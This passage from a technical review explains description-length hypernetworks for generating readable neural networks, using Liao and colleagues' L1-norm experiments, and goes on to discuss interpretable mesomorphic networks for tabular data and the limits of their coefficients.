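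Read strictly, the minimum description length principle fixes the value of β. If L is the average number of nats needed to send a label and there are n labels, the whole message takes nL + KL nats. Dividing by n gives L + KL/n, so β must be 1/n. Liao and colleagues generate new training examples continually, so they have no fixed n, and their L is an error in a numerical answer rather than a message length. They instead use β to control complexity, which is reasonable but means that no single setting gives the "true" shortest description.

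### One training run for every price

Training a separate hypernetwork for each β would be slow, so Liao and colleagues add a third network that generates the hypernetwork's weights from log β. This small network has hidden layers of 100 and 10 neurons. It outputs two lists, a and b, and the hypernetwork's weights are a × σ(b), where σ is a non-linear function. This lets b strengthen or weaken individual weights as β changes.

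At each training step, the program draws a random β, and the third network generates a hypernetwork for it. That hypernetwork generates a target network, and the program measures the target's error and the total KL. Gradient descent then adjusts the whole chain. After training, a researcher can enter any β within the range and get a target network without retraining.

The idea comes from Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, who wanted one system to cover every trade-off between competing goals, such as accuracy and fairness. They report that training it took about as long as training an ordinary model for one trade-off. Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Rate VAE*, used a similar method for networks that compress and reconstruct data, where the trade-off is between reconstruction error and KL divergence. Their single training run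 matched and often beat separate runs for each value of β, the weight on KL divergence.

This works best when the ideal weights change gradually with β. Navon and colleagues prove that this holds near a given trade-off if the loss satisfies a condition on its curvature. In the example above, however, the ideal network changes abruptly at β = 0.0005. A small, smooth network may not reproduce that jump well, and weights halfway between two good networks can easily be bad. A poor result near such a jump might therefore be caused by the third network.

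Some networks cannot be selected by any value of β. Suppose a third candidate has an error of 0.08 and a complexity of 100 nats. It is on the Pareto frontier, but a straight line between the other two candidates passes through an error of 0.07 at 100 nats, so for every β at least one of them has a lower sum of error and β times complexity. If the third candidate's error were 0.06, it would be below the line and would have the lowest sum for β between 0.0004 and 0.0006.

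The same problem ruled out the 20-term model of borrowers earlier. Navon and colleagues point out that a weighted sum reaches only the convex part of a frontier, and *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) repeats the warning for the design of physical structures. Navon and colleagues also tried aiming for a chosen ratio between the losses, which avoids the problem but takes longer to run. Liao and colleagues use the weighted sum, so their family may be missing some networks, possibly including one of middling complexity that a reader would have preferred.

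### What the charge does to accuracy

Penalising the information in a network can make it more or less accurate, depending on the task. Abudy and colleagues studied artificial languages with exact rules, such as strings of correctly matched brackets. They started from networks that solved each task perfectly and let the genetic algorithm change them. On the bracket task, the description-length penalty kept the network at 113 bits and its test loss within 0.1% of the best possible. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights led to a network of 753 bits with a test loss 7.5% above the best possible, and a penalty on their squared size led to one of 1,140 bits with a test loss 10.7% above it. Both of these networks fitted the training examples better than the 113-bit network did, so their extra bits had encoded accidental patterns in those examples.

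Blier and Ollivier found the opposite with the photographs in CIFAR-10. The network with the best description length, as measured by KL divergence, classified fewer than 70% of new images correctly. The network with the best description length under a second method classified 93.3% correctly. In the second method, Alice and Bob start with the same untrained network. Alice sends a few labels, both of them train on those, and she uses the improved network to encode the next few, so she never sends any weights. The whole message took 45,300 bits, compared with 89,000 for the KL method.

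So the KL total can greatly overstate how long a description a good network needs, and a penalty based on it may push training towards networks that are too small. Liao and colleagues could not easily use the second method instead, because it gives one total for a whole training run, not the information in each weight. Their task is closer to the artificial languages, since it has a short exact rule. The results on photographs better indicate what might happen if someone applied the same penalty to a large practical network.

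### Short descriptions and human readers

Liao and colleagues argue that simpler weights are easier for people to analyse, and this is the main motivation they give for their work. They also suggest that, since generative models have learned to produce text and images people can understand, a generative model of weights might produce understandable weights. The analogy is weak because those models were trained on text and images that people had made or chosen, while the hypernetwork is given no examples of networks that people find clear.

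A more serious difficulty is that the description length leaves out the decoder, which Bob must already have to use Alice's message. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* lists a similar assumption for bits-back coding, that the receiver already knows p. Liao and colleagues do not count the hypernetwork's own weights or those of the network above it. In some of their training runs, the total KL was close to zero at every β and the target networks still worked, so the uncounted weights must have contained the algorithm.

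Leaving these weights uncharged is defensible because their number is fixed. At a fixed precision, they would add the same length to every message, so charging for them would not change which target network has the shortest one. But the penalty therefore does nothing to keep their values simple. Only the architecture does that, because the same operations have to produce all 816 weights. A total of zero nats means that the decoder needed no memorised values, but the target network could still be complex in an absolute sense.

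Random weights also add nothing to the measured complexity. The hypernetwork draws its random numbers from a fixed distribution, so it could fill a target network with noise at zero nats. Sending one particular list of random numbers would take many nats, but here any list will do. This matters in practice because the simplest networks that Liao and colleagues obtained rely on randomly generated weights.

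Even without free randomness, a short rule can produce something unreadable, like the output of the random-number generator mentioned earlier. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual measures of complexity count such output as simple because they assume unlimited computing power. The paper proposes a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. Epiplexity depends on the observer, which seems right for readability. However, the paper estimates it from how neural networks learn from data, and a person may not be able to understand the structure that a network can extract.

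In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) restate the objection as a condition. They divide the complexity of an explanation into representation complexity, which is the length needed to describe a model's parts and how they connect, and interpretation complexity, which is the length needed to relate those parts to ideas a person already has. Compressing a model improves the explanation only if representation complexity falls by at least as much as interpretation complexity rises. Suppose compression reduces representation complexity from 300 bits to 200. The explanation improves if interpretation complexity rises from 100 bits to 150, but gets worse if it rises to 220.

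Liao and colleagues' KL total measures only the first kind of complexity. Gauderis and colleagues show that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to parts that people find easier, but somebody has to choose such a code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) makes the related point that the distribution assumed for the weights determines which weights count as short. Abudy and colleagues chose their code by hand to match an intuition about simple fractions. In the hypernetwork, training shapes p to reduce the loss, and the objective includes no measure of what people find easy. The best reason to expect readable results is probably that the architecture favours repetition, which people tend to find easy.

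Gauderis and colleagues conjecture that compression and understanding usually go together, because the regularities that help a model are often ones that people use too. They acknowledge that standard complexity models human readers poorly because it assumes unlimited computing power.

The evidence that a KL penalty makes a network easier to interpret is mixed. Liao and Gu used one in a later system for visual puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on which side of the grid it is on. The network's input had 18 blocks of numbers, and the information in 14 of them fell to zero during training. In the other four, which they identified from the KL values, Liao and Gu found the positions of the lines dividing the grid and a table matching colours to directions. This helped them read the facts stored for one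 puzzle, but the network that turned those facts into a picture had 76,000 weights that the penalty did not cover.

In a less encouraging case, Abudy and colleagues built a network by hand for nested addition formulas, with a description of 967 bits, and their search found one of 431 bits that predicted at least as well. Someone who builds a network by hand knows what each part is for, but the search didn't explain what the parts of the shorter network do. The shorter network may be easier to follow because it is smaller, or harder because each part does several jobs. They measured only how well the networks predicted, so their results don't show which.

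### Applying description length after training

Researchers can also work post hoc, looking for a short description of a network that already exists. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits a trained network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The method aims for simple components, with only a few needed for each input. It measures simplicity by rank. A weight matrix of rank 1 computes a single weighted sum of its inputs and outputs multiples of that sum.

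Their ideal loss counts the bits needed to state which components were active on an input and how strongly. With C components and α bits of precision, an active component takes log₂ C bits to identify and needs α bits for each unit of rank. If C is 1,024 and α is 8, three active components of rank 1 take 3 × (10 + 8) = 54 bits, while listing the strength of all 1,024 would take 8,192.

The same formula can be used to decide when to merge two components. Two components of rank 1 that are active on the same input take 36 bits to describe, while a single merged component of rank 2 takes 10 + 16 = 26 bits. Merging shortens the description if the two are nearly always active together, but lengthens it if they are often active separately, because both must then be described whenever either is used. Gradient descent cannot minimise this count directly, so Braun and colleagues use smooth approximations.

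They tested the method on small networks with known mechanisms and recovered them with only small errors. But on a network they had written by hand, minor changes to the training settings produced very different results, and they describe the successful example they show as cherry-picked. Like the hypernetwork, the method counts only part of the description, because its formula covers the use of the components but not the numbers inside them.

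The two methods differ most when the trained network has no short description. Braun and colleagues keep the trained network and its accuracy, so their method cannot find a good explanation. A hypernetwork can change the target network until its description is short, but this may reduce the target's accuracy.

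## What the hypernetwork produced on a simple task

Liao and colleagues tried their hypernetwork on one task, computing the L1 norm of a list of 16 numbers. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, so for (3, −2, 1) it is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The hypernetwork produced three different algorithms for this task, which looks fully understood. Before the experiments, the researchers had expected only the obvious method, which uses two neurons for each input.

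The 48 hidden neurons of each target network used swish, a smoothed version of ReLU: swish(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Swish returns 2.86 for an input of 3 and −0.14 for an input of −3. The target networks' inputs came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The L1 norm of 16 such inputs has a mean of 12.77 and a standard deviation of 2.41. Liao and colleagues shifted and rescaled the correct answers to have mean 0 and variance 1, so a network that always outputs the average has a mean squared error of 1.

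They repeated the training with 33 random seeds and saved models along the way. From each saved model, they generated target networks at 30 values of β, evenly spaced on a log scale between 10⁻¹² and 1. Liao's (2024) master's thesis, *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, reprints the study and includes charts that run to 200,000 training steps.

### Two exact formulas

The expected method, which Liao and colleagues call the double-sided algorithm, repeats the two-neuron network for |x| once for each input. For (3, −2, 1), the neurons that respond to positive inputs return 3, 0 and 1, and the neurons that respond to negative inputs return 0, 2 and 0, for a total of 6. The method needs 2n hidden neurons for n inputs, or 32 for this task.

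The second method, the pudding algorithm, starts from a different formula for the absolute value:

|x| = 2 ReLU(−x) + x.

If x is positive, the first term is zero and x remains. If x is negative, the first term is −2x, and adding x leaves −x. Adding this up over all the inputs gives

L1 norm = 2 × (sum of ReLU(−xᵢ)) + (sum of xᵢ).

For (3, −2, 1), this is 2 × (0 + 2 + 0) + (3 − 2 + 1) = 4 + 2 = 6. The hypernetwork also produced the mirror image, which doubles the positive inputs and subtracts the sum of all three inputs: 2 × (3 + 0 + 1) − (3 − 2 + 1) = 8 − 2 = 6.

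The pudding algorithm uses fewer neurons than the double-sided algorithm because the plain sum is linear, so one neuron can compute it for all the inputs. If a ReLU neuron's bias c is large enough, subtracting c from its output recovers the input s, since ReLU(s + c) − c = s whenever s is at least −c. With c = 40 and s = 2, the neuron returns 42, and subtracting 40 leaves 2. The algorithm therefore needs n + 1 hidden neurons for n inputs, or 17 for 16 inputs. In the three-input example, it needs four, while the double-sided algorithm needs six.

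With n + 1 neurons, the formula is exact only for inputs of limited size. If s were −50, the neuron above would contribute −40 instead of −50. This hardly matters for 16 normal inputs, because their sum has a standard deviation of 4. Replacing that neuron with a pair makes the formula exact for every input, since ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s, and brings the total to n + 2.

Liao and colleagues had not thought the L1 norm could be computed with so few hidden neurons. This is their best evidence that people can learn a method they had missed from a hypernetwork. The formula is short enough to check in a minute, though, and others may have used it before.

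The generated networks followed the formula only roughly. Typically, 16 hidden neurons each handled one input, and the other 32 all computed the plain sum of the inputs, though one would have been enough. The 16 neurons also picked up part of that sum, which moves their bends away from zero. The equation Liao and colleagues print for this version leaves out the sizes of the weights, so it shows which connections exist but can't be used to calculate the error.

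Swish changes both methods in the same way. The two formulas still agree, because swish(x) − swish(−x) equals x, but they now give x × tanh(x/2), a curve with a rounded corner. It returns 2.72 for an input of 3 and 0.12 for an input of 0.5. Multiplying the incoming weights by 8 and dividing the outgoing ones by 8 sharpens the corner, so that an input of 0.5 gives 0.48. Both methods therefore need some strong incoming weights. Liao and colleagues found the double-sided networks more accurate than the pudding networks. Since the ideal formulas are equivalent, the difference must come from how well the hypernetwork implemented them.

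### An approximation made of random weights

In the third method, the convexity algorithm, each of the 48 hidden neurons takes a random weighted sum of all 16 inputs and applies swish. The network then adds up the results and multiplies by a constant. This works to some extent because the L1 norm is convex, meaning its graph curves upwards like a bowl. Each neuron contributes a slope that rises in one random direction, and many of these slopes added together also form a bowl.

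To work out the bowl's shape, suppose the neurons use ReLU and their incoming weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a given input list, the weighted sums then also follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and their standard deviation is the list's Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. The average output of a neuron is this norm divided by √(2π), or about 0.4 times the norm. For (3, −2, 1), the Euclidean norm is √14 ≈ 3.74, so the average output is about 1.49. The list (3.74, 0, 0) has the same Euclidean norm and gets the same average output, although its L1 norm is 3.74 instead of 6. With enough neurons, the network therefore computes a multiple of the Euclidean norm instead of the L1 norm it was supposed to compute. Swish changes the exact curve, but the average still depends only on the Euclidean norm.

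Liao and colleagues do not calculate how good this approximation could be. A rough estimate, assuming squared error, is possible because the L1 norm equals the Euclidean norm times a factor that depends only on the direction of the list, and for normal inputs the two are independent. With 16 inputs:

- The factor averages 3.24, and the Euclidean norm has a variance of 0.492.
- The best prediction from the Euclidean norm alone is 3.24 times that norm, which has a variance of 3.24² × 0.492 = 5.17.
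- The L1 norm has a variance of 16 × (1 − 2/π) = 5.81.

The Euclidean norm thus explains about 89% of the variance of the L1 norm, which leaves a squared error of 0.11 on the rescaled answers. The share explained approaches 88% as the number of inputs grows.

That figure is a ceiling, approached only with a very large number of random neurons. On the same assumptions, and with equal outgoing weights, 48 neurons would explain only about 37% of the variance, and 1,000 would explain about 83%. ReLU(z) equals |z|/2 + z/2, and the main reason for the shortfall is that the z/2 terms, which should cancel across neurons, cancel poorly when there are only 48. The hypernetwork may have done better by producing a more suitable distribution. Liao and colleagues report that the distribution was typically symmetric, with one or two peaks.

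A low loss on normally distributed inputs is therefore weak evidence that a network treats each input separately. Unusual inputs would be a better test. For a list with one 4 and fifteen zeros, the correct answer is 4, but a network that relied on the Euclidean norm would answer about 13.

Liao and colleagues call all three algorithms interpretable in hindsight, but the convexity algorithm is interpretable in a weaker sense than the others. A reader can say what each neuron in a double-sided or pudding network is for. The neurons in a convexity network have random weights, so a reader can explain only why their total comes out roughly right.

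### Recognising the algorithms

Liao and colleagues identified the three algorithms by looking at drawings of the networks, which have visibly different symmetries for each algorithm. A program positioned the neurons by minimising an energy that pushes all neurons apart, pulls strongly connected ones together, and draws everything towards the centre, so neurons that work together end up close to each other. Groups can get tangled in two dimensions, so the program started in four and gradually flattened the drawing into two.

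The 33 seeds and 30 values of β gave 990 target networks for each point in training, too many to inspect by eye. Liao and colleagues defined three numbers to sort them automatically. They call these order parameters, after the quantities physicists use to distinguish phases of matter. Two of them use W, the table of weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons.

The strongest connection (the largest absolute value in W) is small in convexity networks, where no single connection has to produce a sharp corner.

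Double-sidedness measures whether every input has both a strongly positive and a strongly negative weight. Each input's score is the size of its most positive or most negative weight, whichever is smaller. Double-sidedness is the lowest of these scores divided by the median weight size. The invented weights below show how the two numbers distinguish the algorithms.

| Weights leaving each input | Strongest connection | Double-sidedness |
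|---|---|---|
| Double-sided: 5, −5, and the rest 0.01 | 5 | 5/0.01 = 500 |
| Pudding: −5, and the rest 0.1 | 5 | 0.1/0.1 = 1 |
| Convexity: spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.5/0.25 = 2 |

The remaining order parameter, seed dependence, compares W with a second table, V, that the same hypernetwork generates from fresh random numbers. It is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables, divided by the sum of all the squared weights in both. It is 0 if the tables are identical, and about 1 if their weights are unrelated and average zero. A low value suggests that the hypernetwork has memorised where each weight goes, and a high value suggests that it places the weights at random.

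The real networks fell roughly into three clusters. Liao and colleagues drew the boundaries between the clusters by hand, after they had recognised the algorithms in the drawings. They could use the order parameters to apply their interpretation to every saved network, but this is not an independent check that the interpretation is right.

### The sequence during training

Networks always learned the convexity algorithm first. Those that moved on changed to either the pudding or the double-sided algorithm, and some pudding networks later became double-sided. In many runs, networks at high values of β kept the convexity algorithm to the end, while those at low values passed through several algorithms. The value of β separating these two groups rose during training and then settled. Liao and colleagues describe five patterns of development but do not give the number of runs in each. They report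 that pudding was the most common algorithm.

The convexity algorithm's early lead makes sense, because the hypernetwork receives random numbers for every weight and only has to pass them on in some form. The pudding algorithm requires a separate hidden neuron for each input, which means choosing which neuron goes with which input. There are about 5 × 10²⁵ ways to match 16 inputs with different neurons out of 48. If all are equally likely beforehand, specifying one takes about 59 nats, the natural logarithm of that number.

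These nats add nothing useful, since every matching gives the same function, but the hypernetwork still needs them to memorise a particular one. Liao and Gu describe the same effect in their puzzle solver, which needs more bits whenever it uses stored information to break a symmetry. Larger symmetries require more bits to break.

The nats required for the matching can explain why high values of β preserve the convexity algorithm. Suppose a convexity network has an error of 0.6 and a pudding network has an error of 0.01. If the pudding network needs 59 more nats, its sum of error and β × KL is lower only when 59β is less than 0.59, which means β is below 0.01. The boundary probably rises during training because the hypernetwork gets better at building accurate pudding networks, so their lower error outweighs the KL term at higher values of β.

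### Pudding for nearly zero nats

One of the five patterns did not fit this account. In it, the hypernetwork switched to the pudding algorithm and became insensitive to β, and its total KL was nearly zero at every value of β. Liao and colleagues suspected that in these runs the hypernetwork matched inputs with neurons at random each time it generated a network, so it had no matching to memorise. In the other runs that produced pudding, the KL usually rose considerably as β fell, which suggested that the hypernetwork had memorised a matching.

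They tested this by removing the encoder, the part of the hypernetwork with learned values for individual weights. (One sentence of the paper attributes the memorised matching to the decoder, but according to the description of the method, only the encoder has these learned values.) The system then drew the numbers for its channel from the decoder's distribution p instead of the encoder's distribution q. This should make no difference if the matching is random, because p and q are then almost the same, but it should destroy a memorised matching supplied by the encoder.

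As predicted, the hypernetwork still built working pudding networks without the encoder in the runs with almost no KL, but not in the other runs. This is the most convincing experiment in the study, because the prediction could easily have failed. The result also means the decoder had learned a procedure for making matchings. If the hypernetwork assigned each input to one of the 48 neurons independently, the chance that no two inputs shared a neuron would be about 6%, so it probably coordinates the assignments through its attention components.

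These runs weaken the claim that the hypernetwork gives a family of networks ranked by complexity. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the Pareto frontier here collapses to a single point, so there is no range of networks from simple to accurate. The runs also undermine comparisons between seeds. The same algorithm had a KL total near zero in one run and many nats in another, so the total depends on how the hypernetwork built a network as well as on what the network does. If the hypernetwork can produce the pudding algorithm with a KL total near zero, the convexity algorithm is no simpler by this measure and is less accurate.

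Liao and colleagues rank the convexity algorithm as the simplest, then pudding, then double-sided, but counting parts gives a different order. The table uses the smallest form of the pudding and double-sided algorithms, and the 48-neuron form of the convexity algorithm.

| | Convexity | Pudding | Double-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 48 | 17 | 32 |
| Non-zero weights | 816 | 49 | 64 |
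| Rank by simplicity, according to Liao and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank by accuracy, according to Liao and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Someone who cares about the number of connections would rank the convexity algorithm last. It ranks first in the study because random weights add nothing to the measured complexity and are easy for the hypernetwork to produce. Within a run where the KL rises as β falls, lowering β still moves from crude networks to accurate ones, so β is useful even if the ranking depends on what the hypernetwork happened to learn.

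### Networks of other sizes

If a hypernetwork matches inputs with neurons at random, its method should not depend on having exactly 16 inputs and 48 hidden neurons. Liao and colleagues had one of the hypernetworks with almost no KL generate networks of many other sizes, up to about 30 inputs and 80 hidden neurons, without further training. Many of these did about as well as the original size. Larger networks could also have low loss, as long as the number of hidden neurons grew with the number of inputs.

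Their chart outlines the network sizes with a loss of 0.07 and those with a loss of 0.15. How good these losses are depends on how they were measured. Liao labels the losses in the encoder test as root-mean-square error, the square root of the mean squared error, and the size chart probably uses the same measure. In that case, a loss of 0.07 leaves about 0.5% of the variance unexplained and a loss of 0.15 leaves about 2%. The best network that used only the Euclidean norm would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.33, so networks inside either outline must be computing something more precise. If the chart showed mean squared error instead, 0.15 would be worse than the 0.11 that the Euclidean norm alone can reach, and the outer outline would be little evidence of a more precise computation.

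Liao and colleagues conclude that the hypernetwork has found a general way to build networks for lists of any length. The evidence covers lists up to about twice the length used in training, which is a good result but doesn't show that the method works for any length. Ordinary training doesn't generalize in this way, because it produces 816 specific numbers that can't be extended to handle a seventeenth input. A construction rule that works at several sizes also makes the larger network easier to study, because someone could generate a network with three or four inputs, work out what it does by hand, and then look for the same pattern in the larger one.

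### Lower loss, but a harder network to read

Liao and colleagues also trained the same 16-48-1 network directly with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. This network reached a lower loss than the networks from the hypernetwork. They don't report the size of the difference, so we don't know how much performance the more readable networks lose.

The drawing of the Adam network was tangled, and Liao and colleagues only hypothesize about how it works. They think it resembles a disorderly pudding network, in which each input has several hidden neurons that together create a bend at zero, and the remaining neurons connect to all the inputs and correct the slopes.

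A small example shows how this could work. The slope of |x| changes from −1 to 1 at zero, so the neurons for an input must together create a change of 2. Suppose an input has three neurons that respond when it is positive, with a combined slope of 1.2, and two that respond when it is negative, with a combined slope of −0.8. The change is 2, as required, but both slopes are too high by 0.2, so the shared neurons have to contribute −0.2x. For x = 2, the total is then 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, and for x = −2 it is 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.

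Many other combinations would work equally well, and nothing in training favors using the same one for each input. The shared neurons have to supply a different correction for every input, and they do this through weights of random sign and size. A reader who had worked out how the network handles one input would have to start again for the next. In a tidy pudding network, all the inputs follow the same pattern.

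The generated networks' higher loss may have a cause other than their simplicity. Both kinds of target network have the same architecture, so in principle they can express the same functions. At β = 10⁻¹², even 1,000 nats add only a billionth to the training objective, so the penalty has almost no effect. If the networks generated at this setting still do worse than the Adam network, that is probably because a hypernetwork is harder to train, particularly when it has to work for every value of β. A better training method might then reduce the gap without making the networks less readable.

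Liao and colleagues compared the hypernetwork only with plain Adam, not with Adam plus a penalty on the weights or a step that removes weak connections. These additions take less compute than a hypernetwork, and either might also have found the double-sided and pudding algorithms, since both algorithms need very few connections. The experiment shows that a hypernetwork can produce a tidy network for this task, but not that a hypernetwork is necessary.

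### How much rests on one small task

Liao and colleagues describe their work as a preliminary report and hope to extend the analysis to more realistic problems. The L1 norm is an unusually favourable task for their method. Every input is handled the same way, so a network can solve the task by repeating one pattern, which the hypernetwork is designed to do. The norm also has a short exact formula that a reader can compare with the weights. A task such as recognising photographs has neither advantage, and the study provides no evidence of what the hypernetwork would produce there.

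Only the researchers interpreted the networks, and they knew the correct function, had designed the hypernetwork and could look at as many drawings as they liked. They did not ask anyone else to rebuild a network from their account of it. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) later ran that kind of test in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, using an AI model to rebuild networks written by AI agents. A simple, direct check would have been to replace the weights of a generated network with the ideal weights from the pudding formula and measure how closely the two networks' answers agreed, including on lists unlike the training data.

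There has been little direct follow-up. Liao's thesis repeats the experiment without extending it to another task, but it describes the aim differently, treating the hypernetwork as a machine's interpretation of what good weights look like. It notes that properties people find readable, such as few connections and repeated circuits, appeared without being explicitly trained for. *Isaac Liao Resume*, which runs to December 2025, lists no later paper on generating readable networks with hypernetworks.

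Liao continued to work on description length with Gu, applying it to visual puzzles. Their network, trained only on the puzzle it was solving, solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in a well-known set. Liao and Gu also tried placing several channels with a KL penalty one after another, as in the L1 hypernetwork, but the first carried all the information, so they kept only one. This suggests that a successor to the L1 hypernetwork might be simpler, but the result may not carry over because they were compressing puzzles rather than weights.

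In *Weight-Space Physics*, Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues have since applied the idea of readable hypernetworks to simulations of quantum fields. They ask whether a hypernetwork can produce the parameters of a network that generates samples for these simulations, so that the network doesn't have to be trained from scratch for each new physical theory. Physicists know a good deal about how such theories vary with their settings, so readers can compare the weights with known physics, as they could with the formula for the L1 norm.

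## Hypernetworks that write a linear model for each input

The hypernetwork of Liao and colleagues writes a network once, and that network applies the same weights to every input. A hypernetwork can also write new weights for each input. If those weights are the coefficients of a linear model, every prediction is a sum that a person can check with a calculator. "Simple" here means that the model applied to each input is linear, though the model as a whole can be as complicated as any deep network.

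In *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023) built a model of this kind for data in rows and columns, such as a bank's loan records. They call it an interpretable mesomorphic network (IMN). In chemistry, "mesomorphic" describes an intermediate state of matter, such as a liquid crystal, and they chose the word because the model is both deep and linear.

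### From an input to its coefficients

An IMN makes a prediction in two steps. A deep network with weights θ reads an input x, which has M features, and outputs an intercept w₀ and M coefficients. The model then applies these numbers to the same input:

f(x) = w₀(x) + w₁(x)x₁ + w₂(x)x₂ + … + w_M(x)x_M.

Unlike in ordinary linear regression, the coefficients w change with x, so f can represent curves and interactions that no single linear model can. To choose between several classes, the deep network outputs one set of coefficients per class, and the class with the highest sum gets the highest probability.

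Training adjusts θ to minimise the prediction error plus λ × (|w₀| + |w₁| + … + |w_M|). This second term, called an L1 penalty, pushes the coefficients towards zero, which should leave fewer for a person to read.

Kadra and colleagues rescale the features so that each has an average of 0, and define the contribution of feature m as w_m × x_m. Suppose a borrower has an income of −1 and a debt of 2, measured in standard deviations from the average. The deep network writes an intercept of 0.2 and coefficients of 0.5 for income and −0.8 for debt. The score for repayment is 0.2 − 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.9, and debt contributes −1.6 of it. If the debt were average and the coefficients stayed the same, the score would rise to −0.3. But the coefficients would probably change too, because the deep network writes new ones for each input. The contribution is therefore exactly what debt adds to this score, but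 it does not necessarily show how the score would change if the borrower owed less.

Kadra and colleagues measure a feature's importance across a whole dataset by averaging its absolute contribution over all rows. On a mushroom dataset, where smell alone almost determines whether a mushroom is edible, this method correctly ranked smell first.

### Accuracy on 35 datasets

Kadra and colleagues compared IMN with other methods on 35 classification datasets, ranging from 690 to 539,383 rows. They measured AUROC, which for two classes is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

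IMN did significantly better than logistic regression and single decision trees, the standard interpretable methods in the comparison. It did not differ significantly from CatBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, or from TabResNet, a black-box network nearly identical to IMN's deep network but which predicts the answer directly. Kadra and colleagues therefore call the explanations a "free lunch".

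The lack of a significant difference does not show that the methods are equally accurate. The test compares average ranks, and with five methods and 35 datasets it detects a difference only if two averages differ by about one place. The results for individual datasets, which Kadra and colleagues also give for untuned settings, suggest that IMN is slightly worse. CatBoost had the higher AUROC on 24 datasets and IMN on 7, with 4 ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 300 times. TabResNet did better than IMN on 20 datasets and worse on 8, which by the same calculation would occur about once in 28 times. On average, IMN trails CatBoost by only 0.010 and TabResNet by 0.003, so anyone who values the coefficients might accept the difference.

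*HyConEx* (Marszalek, Movsum-zada and colleagues, 2025) notes that newer networks for tabular data, such as TabPFN, now match or exceed CatBoost's accuracy.

### Testing the explanations

Kadra and colleagues tested IMN's contributions on XAI-Bench, a set of synthetic datasets for evaluating explanations, against post hoc methods including LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a linear model to a black box's outputs near one input. SHAP divides a prediction among the features by comparing predictions with and without each one. IMN is far faster than both because it computes its coefficients while making the prediction. On one census dataset, it took 0.02 seconds, while SHAP took 565 seconds.

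The benchmark used three datasets and five measures of quality, giving 15 comparisons. IMN and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP, each came first or tied for first in seven. Five of IMN's seven were on the dataset where the right answer is a linear function of the features, so one set of coefficients is correct for every input and a hypernetwork is unnecessary. On the other two datasets, IMN came first only for infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the model's response to a change in the input. Another measure tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest are the ones whose removal matters most. On the non-linear dataset, IMN scored 0.621 on this measure and Kernel SHAP scored 0.970.

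Kadra and colleagues also tested how far each linear model can be trusted beyond its own input. They used a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, which IMN classified without mistakes. For each point, they used the linear model written for it to classify its nearest neighbours from each class.

| Number of neighbours | Classified correctly | Classified wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 16% |
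| 25 | 82% | 18% |
| 50 | 78% | 22% |
| 100 or 200 | 77% | 23% |

Some decline is inevitable because a straight line cannot follow the curved boundary between the crescents. The figure for 10 neighbours is more worrying, because the linear model is wrong about roughly one in six of these closest points, while the full network gets them all right. The linear model still does better than guessing, which would get 50% right, so it does contain information about its surroundings.

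### Why the linear form guarantees nothing

The linear form of the IMN formula explains nothing by itself, because any function can be written that way. For a black-box network F, setting w₀(x) = F(x) and every other coefficient to 0 reproduces F's predictions exactly. All the complexity is then hidden in the intercept, and a reader would conclude from the coefficients that no feature matters.

This problem was known before IMN. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) considered a linear model whose coefficients come from a deep network. They wrote that, without further constraints, such a model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network.

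Many networks also have a linear model for each input. Networks made of ReLUs are piecewise linear, and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) treats them as collections of linear models, each of which applies in its own neighbourhood. The two-neuron network for |x| is f(x) = x for positive inputs and f(x) = −x for negative ones. Its coefficient of 1 or −1 is also the true local effect of x, since raising x from 3 to 3.1 raises the output by 0.1. The coefficients of an IMN need not match the true local effects of its inputs.

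The effect of a small change in feature j is the derivative of f. Because the coefficients depend on x, the product rule gives

∂f/∂xⱼ = wⱼ + ∂w₀/∂xⱼ + Σₘ xₘ ∂wₘ/∂xⱼ.

The reader sees only wⱼ. The remaining terms describe how the deep network changes the intercept and the coefficients as xⱼ changes, and wⱼ equals the true local effect only if these terms sum to zero.

The coefficients give the effect of changing the features they multiply if the intercept and coefficients are constant near x, as they are within each linear region of a ReLU network. They also do so if the deep network computes the coefficients from one set of features and applies them to another, as in *The Contextual Lasso* (2023). For example, a model could compute a price per square metre from a house's location and multiply it by the floor area. The floor area doesn't influence any coefficient, so the price per square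 metre is exactly how much one more square metre adds to the predicted price. An IMN doesn't separate the features this way, and every feature can influence every coefficient.

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) shows that an IMN's coefficients can be far from the true effects even when its prediction is correct. Suppose that y = x₁ + 3x₂, so the true effects are 1 and 3. For the input (2, 4), y is 14. An IMN could output the coefficients 1 and 3, but it could equally well use w₁ = (x₁ + 3x₂)/x₁ and w₂ = 0, which gives the coefficients 7 and 0 for this input and still predicts 14.

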